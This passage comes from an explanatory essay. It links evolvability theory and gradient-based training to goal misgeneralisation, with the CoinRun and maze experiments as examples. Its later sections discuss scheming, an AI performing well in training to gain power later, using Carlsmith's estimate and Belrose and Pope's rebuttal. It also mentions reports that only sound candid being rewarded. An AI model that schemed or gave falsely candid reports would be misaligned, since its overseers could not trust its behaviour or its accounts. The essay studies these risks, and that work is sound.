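These limits apply when each response is simply right or wrong. Feldman notes that many biological responses are a matter of degree, such as how much of a protein a cell makes. Suppose that a rule can give any value between −1 and 1, and that the penalty is its squared distance from the right answer. If the right answer is 1, raising a response from 0.9 to 1 reduces the penalty by 0.01, while raising it from −0.5 to −0.4 reduces the penalty by 0.29. The total score then reflects how wrong the responses were, as well as how often they were wrong.

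There is also a more exact way to see why this helps. The average penalty is

E[(f − r)²] = 1 − 2E[f · r] + E[r²],

where E means the average over D. The last term does not involve f, but it does depend on D. It therefore supplies the kind of information that was missing from correlational queries when the distribution was unknown. With squared penalties, every class that is learnable from statistical queries over all distributions is also evolvable over all distributions.

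Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, showed that "and" rules can then evolve over every distribution without performance ever falling. The 2011 paper extended this to threshold rules whose weighted sum always stays a reasonable distance from the threshold. Each mutation adds or subtracts a small multiple of one condition, or of a constant, and cuts off any response beyond −1 or 1. Until the rule is nearly perfect, at least one of these mutations measurably improves it.

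| Ideal function | Fixed distribution, right or wrong | Every distribution, right or wrong | Every distribution, squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in exactly one situation | evolvable | evolvable | evolvable |
| "And" rules | evolvable | not evolvable | evolvable |
| Decision lists | evolvable | not evolvable | evolvable |
| Parity | not evolvable (uniform) | not evolvable | not evolvable |

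Parity remains out of reach because the only term in the squared penalty that involves f is still a correlation.

Selection can reach even more behaviours when the ideal responses are themselves numbers. *Distribution Free Evolvability of Polynomial Functions over all Convex Loss Functions* (Paul Valiant, 2011) gives a single scheme that evolves linear functions and polynomials of any fixed degree over every distribution. The scheme works for every convex penalty, meaning one that rises at least as steeply for large errors as for small ones.

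### Recombination and moving targets

Sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents, but each offspring still has only one total score. That score is a correlational query, so recombination does not make parity evolvable. However, Kanade showed that for some classes recombination greatly reduces the number of generations needed. This requires a larger population, in which many variants are tested in parallel and recombination combines the useful results.

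When the target changes over time, evolution may lose the progress it has made. Kanade and colleagues measure this drift as the fraction of situations in which the right answer changes from one generation to the next. If some mutation always improves performance by at least 1/b until the rule is nearly perfect, evolution can keep up with a drift of 1/(16b), because each generation gains more than it loses to drift.

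For "and" rules over the uniform distribution, this gives a tolerated drift of ε²/144, regardless of the number of conditions. With ε = 0.1, the right answer may change in one situation out of 14,400 per generation. For linear separators, which answer according to which side of a boundary a situation falls on, the rate is ε/(8π³n) if the distribution is the same in every direction. With n = 100, that is about one situation in 250,000. If the inputs follow independent normal distributions of unknown spread, the guaranteed rate falls to ε⁶/(2304n), or about one situation in 230 billion for the same ε and n. The proofs guarantee these rates, but evolution may tolerate faster drift.

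### Rewarding partial success

These theorems support an inference about training, though none of them is about goals. If partial versions of a behaviour get no reward, selection cannot build that behaviour directly, except by luck. Suppose a trainer wants a coding agent to report flaws in its own earlier work. The agent has to notice the flaw, trace it to its own change and write an honest report. If only the finished report is rewarded, an agent that can do two of these things scores no higher than one that can do none. If each ability appears independently in 1% of variants, one variant in a million has all three. If the task needed six such abilities, it would be one in a trillion. A report that only sounds candid may get some reward from the start, and selection would then favour it.

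Staged targets can greatly reduce the number of variants that selection has to try, as the parity example shows. Suppose again that 30 of 100 switches are hidden, and that a trainer first rewards the parity of just two of them. There are only 4,950 pairs to try. Once the right pair has evolved, its output becomes a new condition, and the trainer rewards the parity of that output and one more hidden switch, for which there are 98 candidates. Adding the remaining switches one at a time brings the total to 29 stages and at most about 7,300 variants, compared with around 10²⁶ if the trainer rewarded only the parity of all 30 from the start.

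But the trainer must already know which switches are hidden in order to set these stages, and someone who knows that could write the rule directly. Staging is more useful when a trainer can recognise the parts of a behaviour but cannot program them, as with the honest report.

The impossibility results also assume that nothing favours one member of the class over another in advance. For any single parity, a trivial scheme succeeds, because its mutations can include that parity. A pretrained language model already produces many complex behaviours some of the time, so selection may only need to make the wanted one more frequent. The parity bound matters most for behaviours that the model never produces and that earn no reward until they are complete.

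Training in stages also rewards the system for more things. An agent first rewarded for flagging suspected flaws may keep flagging flaws when there are none. Even if its final behaviour is exactly what the trainer wanted, the theorems do not establish whether it aims at honest reporting or at one of the intermediate targets.

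## Does gradient descent face the same limits?

In Valiant's model, selection uses one total score per variant, while gradient descent calculates a separate correction for every parameter from examples labeled with the right answers. Gradient descent therefore seems to have much more information, but it averages over those examples before it changes any parameter, and selection cannot learn parity because it also relies on averages.

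### What a gradient contains

Let F(x) be a network's output in situation x and f(x) the right answer, and suppose the trainer wants to minimise the average squared error, E[(f(x) − F(x))²]. ∇F(x) lists, for each parameter, how fast the output at x changes as that parameter increases. The chain rule gives

∇E[(f − F)²] = −2E[f(x) · ∇F(x)] + 2E[F(x) · ∇F(x)].

The term without f can be computed from the situations alone, without the right answers, so the gradient depends on the target only through E[f(x) · ∇F(x)]. For any one parameter, ∇F(x) is a function of x, and the average of its product with f is a correlational query. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) uses this split to connect gradient descent with correlational queries, and *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) counts one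 query per parameter. One step on a network with a million parameters therefore amounts to a million correlational queries. Language models minimise a different error, based on the probability they gave to the right token, but its gradient also depends on the right tokens only through averages of this kind.

In practice, trainers average over a batch of b examples instead of all of D, which leaves a sampling error of about 1/√b. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) treats this error as the query's tolerance, so a batch of 10,000 examples corresponds to a tolerance of about 0.01.

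Making a million queries at once does not help gradient descent learn parity. By the sum-of-squares argument in the previous section, a function with values between −1 and 1 typically has a correlation of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵, with the correct parity among the 2¹⁰⁰ possible for 100 switches. A batch of a million examples has a sampling error of about 10⁻³, a trillion times larger. Every entry in the gradient has this problem, so adding parameters does not solve it.

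### Reinforcement learning and Valiant's performance

The link is even closer for reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent answers +1 or −1 in each situation, and receives a reward of +1 for agreeing with f and −1 for disagreeing. Let π(a|x) be the probability that it gives answer a in situation x, and let r(x) = π(+1|x) − π(−1|x), which is its average answer. The reward for answer a is a · f(x), so the expected reward is

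J = E[π(+1|x) · f(x) − π(−1|x) · f(x)] = E[f(x) · r(x)].

This is Valiant's performance measure for a rule that may answer at random. Its gradient is E[f(x) · ∇r(x)], so the component for each parameter is exactly a correlational query.

The trainer does not know f and so cannot calculate this gradient directly. The standard method samples a situation x and an answer a, observes the reward R, and moves the parameters in the direction R · ∇log π(a|x). Averaged over the agent's possible answers, this is

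Σ π(a|x) · a · f(x) · ∇log π(a|x) = f(x) · Σ a · ∇π(a|x) = f(x) · ∇r(x).

On average, then, each update follows the gradient of performance, the same quantity that selection increases in Valiant's model. According to *F-GRPO* (2026), trainers of language models typically give a reward of 1 for a correct response and either 0 or −1 for a wrong one. If wrong responses get 0, the expected reward becomes (1 + performance)/2, which halves the gradient but doesn't change its direction.

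The agent still differs from Valiant's organism in that it gets a separate reward for each answer, along with the situation that prompted it, while the organism gets one total for all its experiences. If the agent answers +1 and receives a reward of −1, the right answer must have been −1. A learner that recorded each situation with its right answer would have labelled examples, and with enough of them it could solve parity. The trainer's reward provides this information, but the update loses it by averaging. When a language model writes a 1,000-token solution, however, a failing score rules out only one of an astronomical number of possible responses.

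### How single examples can leak through

In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) worked out almost completely how much is lost by averaging in *stochastic gradient descent*, the usual form of gradient descent, which takes each step on a fresh random batch. The answer depends on the batch size b and on the precision ρ, the increment to which the computer rounds each entry of the gradient.

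Stochastic gradient descent can simulate any PAC learner if bρ is below 1/8, where b is the number of examples in each batch and ρ is the numerical precision. If bρ² is larger than a constant times log(Tp/δ), where T is the number of updates, p the number of parameters and δ the allowed probability of failure, it can do no more than a learner with statistical queries. Its power between these two thresholds is unknown. With ten bits of precision (ρ = 1/1,024), the simulation works for any batch of fewer than 128 examples. The statistical-query limit applies once the batch exceeds about a million examples multiplied by the constant and the logarithm.

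The reason is that an average over a small batch reveals a count. Suppose a batch has eight examples and the query is whether x₁ is true. The exact average must be a multiple of 1/8, so a reading of 0.36 with an error below 1/16 means that x₁ is true in exactly three examples. Abbe and colleagues use such counts to isolate a single example. They count how many examples in a batch begin with a certain string of values, and lengthen the string on fresh batches until exactly one example matches. Each further count over matching examples is then 0 or 1, and together these counts reveal the rest of that example, including its right answer. Extracting one example takes on the order of n batches. With coarse rounding, one example changes the average too little to register, so the method fails.

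Once a network can extract examples, it can do anything a PAC learner does with them, such as solve the equations for a parity. But the network in the proof needs the PAC learner's program encoded in its initial parameters, which must be carefully set. Abbe and colleagues say that this looks nothing like current practice, and that their result should not be taken to explain why deep learning works. They add that training often uses only a few bits of precision, which favours the weaker regime. Their network, like Feldman's programmable mutations, was designed for a proof. The proof shows that the limit is not inherent in following gradients, but an ordinary network may still be subject to it.

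### Using the same data twice

A simpler way for ordinary training to go beyond correlational queries is to take two steps on the same example. A correlational query is linear in the right answer y, so it can measure the average of y · φ(x) but not of y² · φ(x). The first step on an example shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to y. The network's response to that example then depends on y, so the gradient at the second step contains y multiplied by a function of y.

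The standard test case is a *single-index* target, which depends on d input numbers only through one hidden direction that the learner has to find. If the inputs follow independent normal distributions and the target curve is the cubic z³ − 3z, the usual method, which uses each example once, needs on the order of d² examples. Lee and colleagues proved that a version that reuses its batches needs only about d examples for any polynomial curve. With d = 1,000, that is roughly a thousand examples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

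*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) simulated this cubic with 5,000 inputs and batches of 15,000 examples. Two steps on the same batch gave a clear correlation with the hidden direction, while the network learned nothing from steps on fresh batches. When the target was symmetric, so that reversing the direction left every answer the same, neither method made progress in a few steps.

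Step size also matters. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, proved that if the first step on each batch is too small, the extra term is negligible and the number of examples needed rises back towards the one-pass figure. They also found that training the network's two layers at different speeds can bring the number below that figure without reusing batches.

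Real training may benefit from reusing data. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) points out that trainers commonly pass over the same data several times and that most datasets contain near-duplicates, but the proofs cover only small networks with artificial inputs. Reuse doesn't help with yes/no targets, so parity stays as hard as before. The extra term, like any other query about such a target, splits into a correlational query and a part that does not depend on the target.

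Reyzin observes more broadly that nearly all standard learning methods have a version that uses only statistical queries. The few exceptions include Gaussian elimination, the method for solving equations that makes parity easy for a PAC learner. In practice, then, gradient training probably faces much the same barrier as selection on problems like parity, though no theorem shows that it must.

### Intermediate steps

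Modern language models also get past this barrier by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose 8 of 16 switches are hidden. A model can compute their parity by finding the parity of each of four pairs, then pairing the four results, then pairing the two that remain. This takes seven parities of two inputs each, and each is easy to learn.

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) analysed this for a one-layer transformer, a simplified form of the network behind language models. If training scores only the final answer, no method that relies on approximate gradients can find a random parity in a polynomial number of steps, at least when an adversary chooses the small errors in those gradients. If the training data also gives the correct value of every intermediate step, the same kind of gradient is enough to learn the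 parity in one update. If the model has to generate the steps itself, a logarithmic number of updates is enough, provided extra data lets it check them.

This is the staging described in the previous section, with all the stages trained at once. It has the same drawback, since someone has to know the right intermediate values. For language models, people have often supplied these values already, because much of the pretraining text contains worked solutions.

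Reinforcement learning can succeed even when such solutions are rare. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies a model pretrained on a mixture in which most texts give the parity of a string of bits directly and a few work through it step by step. Pretraining alone would need extreme amounts of data or computation to learn the task, but reinforcement learning afterwards succeeds, and the model's responses grow longer in the process. Direct answers are right about half the time and worked ones more often, so reward makes worked answers more common. It only has to favour a method the model already learned in pretraining. For a simplified model, the paper proves that this is efficient as long as the share of worked solutions is not exponentially small.

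Reward at the end of a long task does little unless the model already has some chance of completing the task, because partial success earns nothing. The method in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives the model part of a correct solution and rewards it for completing the rest. This makes each remaining step easy to learn on a chain of linked parities, where ordinary reinforcement learning fails.

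### Small mutations follow the gradient

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that a very simple kind of selection turns into gradient descent when its mutations are small.

Their procedure uses a single network. Each round adds an independent random number, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to every parameter. If the error U has not risen, the change stays; otherwise the old parameters return. This is close to Valiant's procedure with one mutant per generation and no tolerance. As σ shrinks, the parameters θ come to follow

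dθ/dt = −(σ/√(2π)) · ∇U/|∇U| + noise,

where ∇U/|∇U| is the direction in which the error rises fastest, scaled to length 1.

A mutation has a part along the gradient and a part sideways to it. For a very small mutation, only the part along the gradient determines whether the error rises, so selection keeps mutations that go downhill and rejects those that go uphill. The sideways parts are equally likely to point either way, so they cancel on average and leave a drift straight downhill. If the procedure sometimes accepts a harmful mutation, with a probability that falls exponentially with the harm, the drift becomes −(βσ²/2) · ∇U, where β sets how strictly it rejects such mutations. This is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

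Whitelam and colleagues checked this by training a network with 90 parameters to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs of mutation and selection scattered around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs almost coincided with it. A deeper network with 7,489 parameters gave the same result with 100 runs. When the procedure accepted some harmful mutations, single runs barely resembled gradient descent, though their average still did. With larger mutations, the two processes no longer matched.

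The scatter is large because most of each mutation is wasted. In the paper's formula, the drift per round is about 0.4σ whatever the size of the network, while the random movement grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For 7,489 parameters, the random movement is about 61σ, roughly 150 times the drift. For a billion parameters, the ratio would be around 56,000. Gradient descent avoids this random movement by calculating the downhill direction.

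Given these figures, it is surprising that Qiu and colleagues improved language models with only 30 variants per round. Probably most directions in a pretrained model have little effect on the score, so random movement along them does little harm. Training a model from scratch is harder. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pretraining a language model with an evolution strategy takes very large populations, and that methods with a single perturbation per update are unsuitable for it, though they work for adjusting a model that is already trained.

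If selection with small mutations and gradient descent lead to the same networks, those networks also behave alike in new situations, as Whitelam and colleagues point out. The fact that only one of the two methods calculates gradients is therefore not enough to show that evolution tends to produce proxies while gradient training does not, or the reverse. The proof does not cover natural selection itself, which acts on populations and on genes whose mutations can have large effects. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complex schemes, with interacting populations or changes to the network's structure, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

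### Frank's law

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has put natural selection and most learning algorithms into one equation. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes a single update as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ,

where Δθ is the change in a network's parameters, or in the average traits of a population.

- f is the *force*, usually the slope of performance with respect to each parameter or trait.
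- M is the *metric*, a matrix that converts the force into movement. In natural selection it records how much each trait varies in the population and how traits vary together. In plain gradient descent it is just the step size, the same for every parameter.
- b is the *bias*, which covers changes that do not come from the current force. One example is momentum, where an algorithm keeps moving in the direction of its earlier steps.
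- ξ is *noise*, which averages zero.

The equation comes from the Price equation, an identity that biologists use to describe change in a population:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w · Δθ).

Here θ̄ is the average trait, w is relative fitness, scaled to average 1, and Δθ on the right is any change in the trait between parent and offspring. Suppose half of a population has a trait value of 1 and a fitness of 0.8, and the other half has a value of 3 and a fitness of 1.2. After selection the groups make up 40% and 60% of the population, and the average trait rises from 2 to 2.2. In Frank's terms, f is the slope of fitness, (1.2 − 0.8)/(3 − 1) = 0.2, and M is the variance of the trait, which is 1. Their product, 0.2, equals the rise in the average trait. If mutation also lowered every offspring's trait by 0.05, b would be −0.05 and the total change would be 0.15.

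Frank is clear that this is a way of dividing change into parts, not a hypothesis that could fail. It therefore cannot show that AI training will repeat what evolution did, but it does help locate the differences. If every member of a population has the same value of a trait, the trait's variance is zero and selection cannot change it, however strong the selection is. Gradient descent can adjust any parameter from the first step, whereas evolution can change a trait only once variation in it appears, and which variations appear affects what evolution builds.

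### How much each signal carries

The opening section gave upper limits on the information a learner receives, about 17 bits per token in pretraining and one bit per attempt from a pass-or-fail reward. The actual amounts depend on how predictable the signal is. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 carries one bit. A pass-or-fail reward averages a full bit per attempt only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the average falls to 0.011 bits, so one bit takes nearly 90 attempts.

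GRPO compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt. With eight answers and a success rate of one in 1,000, all eight fail 99.2% of the time. Every score then equals the group's average, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) adds that the model generates the responses it learns from, so their distribution shifts throughout training, whereas Valiant's theorems assume a fixed distribution D.

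| Process | Feedback | What the feedback is attached to |
|---|---|---|
| Valiant's evolution | one total per variant | the whole rule |
| Evolution strategy | one total per variant | the whole set of parameter changes |
| Reinforcement learning, pass or fail | one score per response | all the tokens in that response |
| Training on worked steps | a right value for each step | each step |
| Pretraining | the right token at each position | each token |

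Evolution strategies are the closest match to Valiant's model. A total score alone is little help in learning something new, but it lets a trainer evaluate a model on almost anything. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) rewards a model when its answer to a question is consistent with what it says, in a separate conversation, about whether it knows the answer. The paper uses an evolution strategy because ordinary gradient training treats the two conversations as unrelated inputs.

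Reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards maximizes the same quantity as evolution in Valiant's model, and it stalls in the same way when partial success earns nothing. The likeness is strongest for tasks the model almost never solves and weakest for those it already solves some of the time. Pretraining is much less like evolution because it supplies a target at every token, and often the intermediate steps as well. Its gradient is still an average, but over many small, learnable problems. Nearly all language models go through pretraining first, so the later, more evolution-like stages build on what the model has already learned.

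All this extra information is about f in the situations that D contains. In ordinary CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end require the same moves, so both goals give the same f and therefore the same gradient. A gradient can lead a network to those moves far faster than a single score can, but it contains no more evidence about which goal the trainer intended.

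## Does good performance show which goal was learned?

In ordinary CoinRun, the proxy and the intended goal always lead to the same behavior. In many other tasks, they lead to different behavior during training, but only in rare situations. Performance is an average over D, so a rule can get all of those situations wrong and still score close to 1.

### Rare situations

The following example applies Valiant's definition of performance but is not from Valiant's paper. An organism faces 20 conditions, each on half the time, independently of the others. The ideal function outputs yes when the first 12 are all on. This happens in 256 of the 1,048,576 possible situations, or one in 4,096.

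Suppose a rule ignores those 12 conditions and gives yes whenever the other eight are all on. It gives yes in 4,096 situations, but yes is correct in only one of them, and it misses 255 of the 256 situations that need a yes. It is therefore wrong in 4,350 situations, about 0.4% of the total, and its performance is 0.992. A rule that never gives yes makes only 256 mistakes and scores even higher.

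| Rule gives yes when | Mistakes | Performance | Right when the first 12 are on |
|---|---|---|---|
| the other eight are on | 4,350 | 0.992 | once in 256 |
| never | 256 | 0.9995 | never |
| 11 of the first 12 are on (always the same 11) | 256 | 0.9995 | always |
| the first 12 are on | 0 | 1 | always |

The second and third rules have the same performance. Suppose the ideal function determines when to shut down a reactor. The third rule would shut it down in every emergency, and just as often when there was no emergency. The second would never shut it down.

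Valiant's theorem about "and" rules counts some outcomes like these as successes. When the target has more conditions than the limit q, adding any condition, relevant or not, improves a short rule. The proof requires only that the rule's length approach q. In the example, swapping one of the eight irrelevant conditions for a relevant one raises performance by about four in a million, so detecting the improvement would take an enormous number of experiences.

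### When conditions change

Suppose the situations stay the same but their frequencies change from D to D′. Let w be the largest factor by which any situation has become more common. If we add up only the situations that a rule gets wrong, then

error under D′ = Σ D′(x) ≤ Σ w · D(x) = w × error under D.

This guarantee always holds, but it can be uninformative. Suppose the organism moves to a place where the first 12 conditions are always on, while the other eight still vary. Each of the 256 remaining situations used to have a probability of 1 in 1,048,576 and now has a probability of 1 in 256, so w is 4,096. For the rule that uses the other eight conditions, the bound on the new error is 17, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 1. For the rule that never gives yes, the bound and the actual error both equal 1.

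To guarantee an error of at most 1% in the new place, the old error would have to be below 2.4 in a million. There are 1,048,576 possible "and" rules on 20 conditions, so the PAC formula from the opening section gives about 6.9 million examples for that lower error, compared with 1,690 for an error of 1% in the old place.

If D′ includes situations that never occurred in D, w is infinite, and no amount of training on D gives a guarantee. Moving the coin in CoinRun creates such situations. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, w fell to 50, because each such level was now at least a fiftieth as common in training as in the test. An agent that still ignored the coin would miss it in about 45% of those levels, which is only 0.9% of all training levels. A 99% success rate in training is therefore compatible with the proxy, and only a higher rate could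 rule it out.

Valiant notes that evolution can continue after the distribution D changes, although performance may drop first. A trainer can also resume training, but only after the system has encountered the new situations and perhaps failed in them.

### Selection of and selection for

Philosophers of biology have long debated what selection favours when two traits always occur together. Elliott Sober distinguishes *selection of* a trait from *selection for* it. In a population where some animals have hearts, the animals that pump blood also make thumping noises. If they outbreed the rest, there has been selection of both traits but selection for pumping alone, because only pumping caused the extra survival and reproduction.

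Sober also describes a toy with balls of three sizes, each size in its own colour. When the toy is shaken, the balls fall through discs with smaller and smaller holes, and only the smallest balls, which are green, reach the bottom. There is selection for small size, and there is selection of green balls only because the green balls are the small ones.

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini deny that selection can make this distinction. As Sober (2010) presents their argument in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, selection favoured pumping and not thumping only if pumping would have spread, and thumping would not, had the two occurred separately. They hold that only two things could make this counterfactual true. One is a mind that selects with a purpose, which nature lacks. The other is laws about selection for traits, and they think there are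 none because a trait's value depends so heavily on its context.

Sober replies that dependence on context does not rule out laws. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the mass of everything else, yet there are laws of gravity. Biology also has general models of what selection favours, such as R. A. Fisher's model of sex ratios. In any population of a certain kind, real or imagined, a surplus of males would create selection for producing daughters.

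More importantly, selection for a trait just means that the trait causes reproductive success, and experiments can test causes. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that someone who gets tipsy on Scotch with ice can find out which one is responsible by trying each without the other. Biologists can do the same by muffling a heart's noise while letting it pump, or by disabling one of two genes that always occur together.

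This is a convincing defence of evolutionary biology, but it helps an AI trainer less. Sober agrees that if two traits are perfectly correlated, selection favours one exactly when it favours the other. An experimenter can discover which trait is the cause, but selection involves no such experiment.

CoinRun is also a harder case than the heart. The heart both pumps and thumps, but only pumping is useful. In CoinRun, an agent can produce the same moves by heading for the coin or by heading right, and either would make it succeed in ordinary levels. If an agent learned to head right, then training selected for heading right, even though the trainer rewarded only getting the coin.

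Fodor's best-known example has this form. Where small black dots are usually flies, a frog that snaps at dots catches as many flies as a frog that snaps at flies. To find out which kind of frog it is, we would have to show it dots that are not flies, which is the same kind of experiment as moving the coin.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Computer scientists meet a similar problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given policy, or way of choosing actions, is optimal. There are usually a great many. The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal (*Inverse Optimization*, 2021).

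Some of this ambiguity is harmless. We can assign any number Φ(s) to each state s of the game and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose Φ measures how far right the character has come, and is zero once the level is over. The agent now gets a bonus for moving right, but over the whole level the bonuses and penalties add up to −Φ(start), whatever route it takes. The best route is therefore the same as before. This holds in every environment, so nobody who cares only about behaviour needs to know which of the two rewards the agent has.

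Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains when an observer knows every optimal action in one environment. A different reward R′ fits equally well if we can give each state a value Ψ(s) such that

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when action a is optimal. In other words, we can choose the value of each state freely, as long as the optimal actions achieve that value and all others fall short. They may fall short by any amount, so the behaviour does not reveal how bad the agent considers the alternatives.

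This freedom becomes a problem when the environment changes. Suppose that in training an action leads to outcome A half the time and outcome B the other half. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of 5 for A and −3 for B. The two rewards therefore lead to the same behaviour in training. But if the action always leads to B after training, its average reward is 1 under the first and −3 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever an action's consequences have changed, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can give that action any average reward in the new one. The theorem assumes that rewards may depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

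More data from the same environment does not help identify an agent's goal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gave a learning method full knowledge of an agent's optimal policy. The method found a reward that led to almost the same policy but was not the true reward. Watching the agent in several environments, or with several discount factors, narrows the set of possible rewards.

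Comparisons by a person who sometimes makes mistakes can also help identify the reward. Suppose a person compares two runs of a game and is more likely to pick the better one when the difference in reward is larger. In the standard model, they might choose correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. A perfect judge would choose correctly every time in both cases, which would reveal only which run was better. Skalse and colleagues show that enough of these noisy comparisons determine the reward for every move possible in the environment. However, real people's mistakes do not follow an exact formula. Even if the comparisons identified what the trainer wants, they would not identify what a system trained on that reward goes on to pursue.

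Researchers who need a single answer often add an assumption to choose among rewards that fit the data equally well. For example, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards that are sparse (zero nearly everywhere) or have some other simple structure. Training a network also relies on an assumption, but it is built into the network and the training method, and nobody may know exactly what it is.

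### The early experiments on goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this in deep reinforcement learning, using small networks that learned arcade-style games from scratch. Besides CoinRun, they ran three maze experiments that showed different ways training can fail to determine which goal a network learns.

In the first, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese that always lay in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, widening the region in steps up to size 16. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but to the researchers' surprise they kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, a few levels with the coin in a random place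 had been enough. One likely reason is that going to the corner first still helps a mouse reach cheese placed nearby, while an agent gets no reward for running past a coin in the middle of a level.

In the second, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on position. The test offered a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. It is hard to call this a mistake, because nothing in training had shown whether the trainer cared about colour or shape.

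In the third experiment, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each opening used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in the corner of the screen.

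Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a wrong goal from incompetence. They compared two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid. Either the agent was heading for some square, or it was following a fixed set of responses with no goal. When an agent went to the place where the goal used to be, the probability that it was heading for a square was 0.9999. When an agent got stuck after starting from a new place, that probability was only 0.07. The method works on a small grid because one can list every possible goal, but they say it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

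The later study *CoinRun* (2023) tried to correct an agent's goal after ordinary training. The agent continued to learn on levels where the coin had moved, this time without any reward information, and nevertheless learned to go for the coin. Such levels can reveal that two possible goals require different behaviour, but not which goal the trainer wanted, so the preference for the coin must have come from the design of the algorithm.

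### What inductive bias adds

Bayes' rule shows why the design matters so much. For two possible goals,

odds after training = odds before training × (probability of the data given goal 1 ÷ probability of the data given goal 2).

If both goals fit every training level equally well, the fraction is 1. A learner that began with odds of nine to one in favour of the right-hand end would still have those odds after a billion ordinary levels. A network's inductive bias plays a similar role to the starting odds, though networks do not literally apply Bayes' rule.

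Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to favour proxies that are easier to learn. A proxy may be easier to learn because it depends on simpler features, such as a position that is easier to detect than an object. It may also be easier because it provides more frequent feedback, as keys do compared with chests.

The idea that training favours simple solutions is ambiguous because "simple" has several meanings, which Carlsmith (2023) separates in *Scheming AIs*. One is the length of the shortest program that does what the network does, which depends on the programming language. Another is the number of parameters the network needs. Training might favour simplicity in this second sense because a network that saves parameters on one thing can use them to do better at another. There is also some evidence that untrained networks with random parameters are more likely to compute simple functions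 than complex ones.

But a simpler goal would free up very little of a large language model, by Carlsmith's rough estimate. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters. Replacing honesty with the simplest goal imaginable would then free up about a millionth of the model. Even this is too high, because the model needs the concept of honesty anyway to understand people and text. The simpler goal could only reduce the parameters that connect the concept to the model's choices. A small game-playing network is different, because it may never need to recognise a coin if it can just run right.

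### Counting possible goals

Another argument is based on how many goals would fit the training data. Carlsmith applies it to *scheming*, in which an AI performs well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose a trainer rewards an AI for collecting gold coins. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well, such as gold coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, including paperclips, staples or happiness, and would collect the coins as a means to it. Many more possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well, so we should expect training to produce a schemer unless we have some reason to think otherwise.

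Carlsmith doubts the strict version of this argument. Factories build cars without difficulty, even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, and each training step could halve the set of candidates, 100 steps would overcome the difference. A large training run may have more than a million. The number of goals in each category may also matter less than which category training favors, just as Bob, who prefers Mexican food, may go to the only Mexican restaurant in a town with ten Chinese ones. Carlsmith also thinks that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do probably hurts it more in training than having a simple goal helps.

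He is persuaded by a looser version, which he calls "hazy". There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. Overall, he put the probability of scheming at about 25% for advanced AI systems that pursue goals, understand their own training and learn by standard methods.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put it at 0.1% or less. They point out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, even though almost all the functions that fit those examples get nearly every other sum wrong. Bad solutions are also easy to reach. When researchers rewarded networks for failing on new data, they found many that had near-perfect training scores but did no better than chance on it. Most of these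 were close to the network that ordinary training had found, which was right on 98.5% of new examples.

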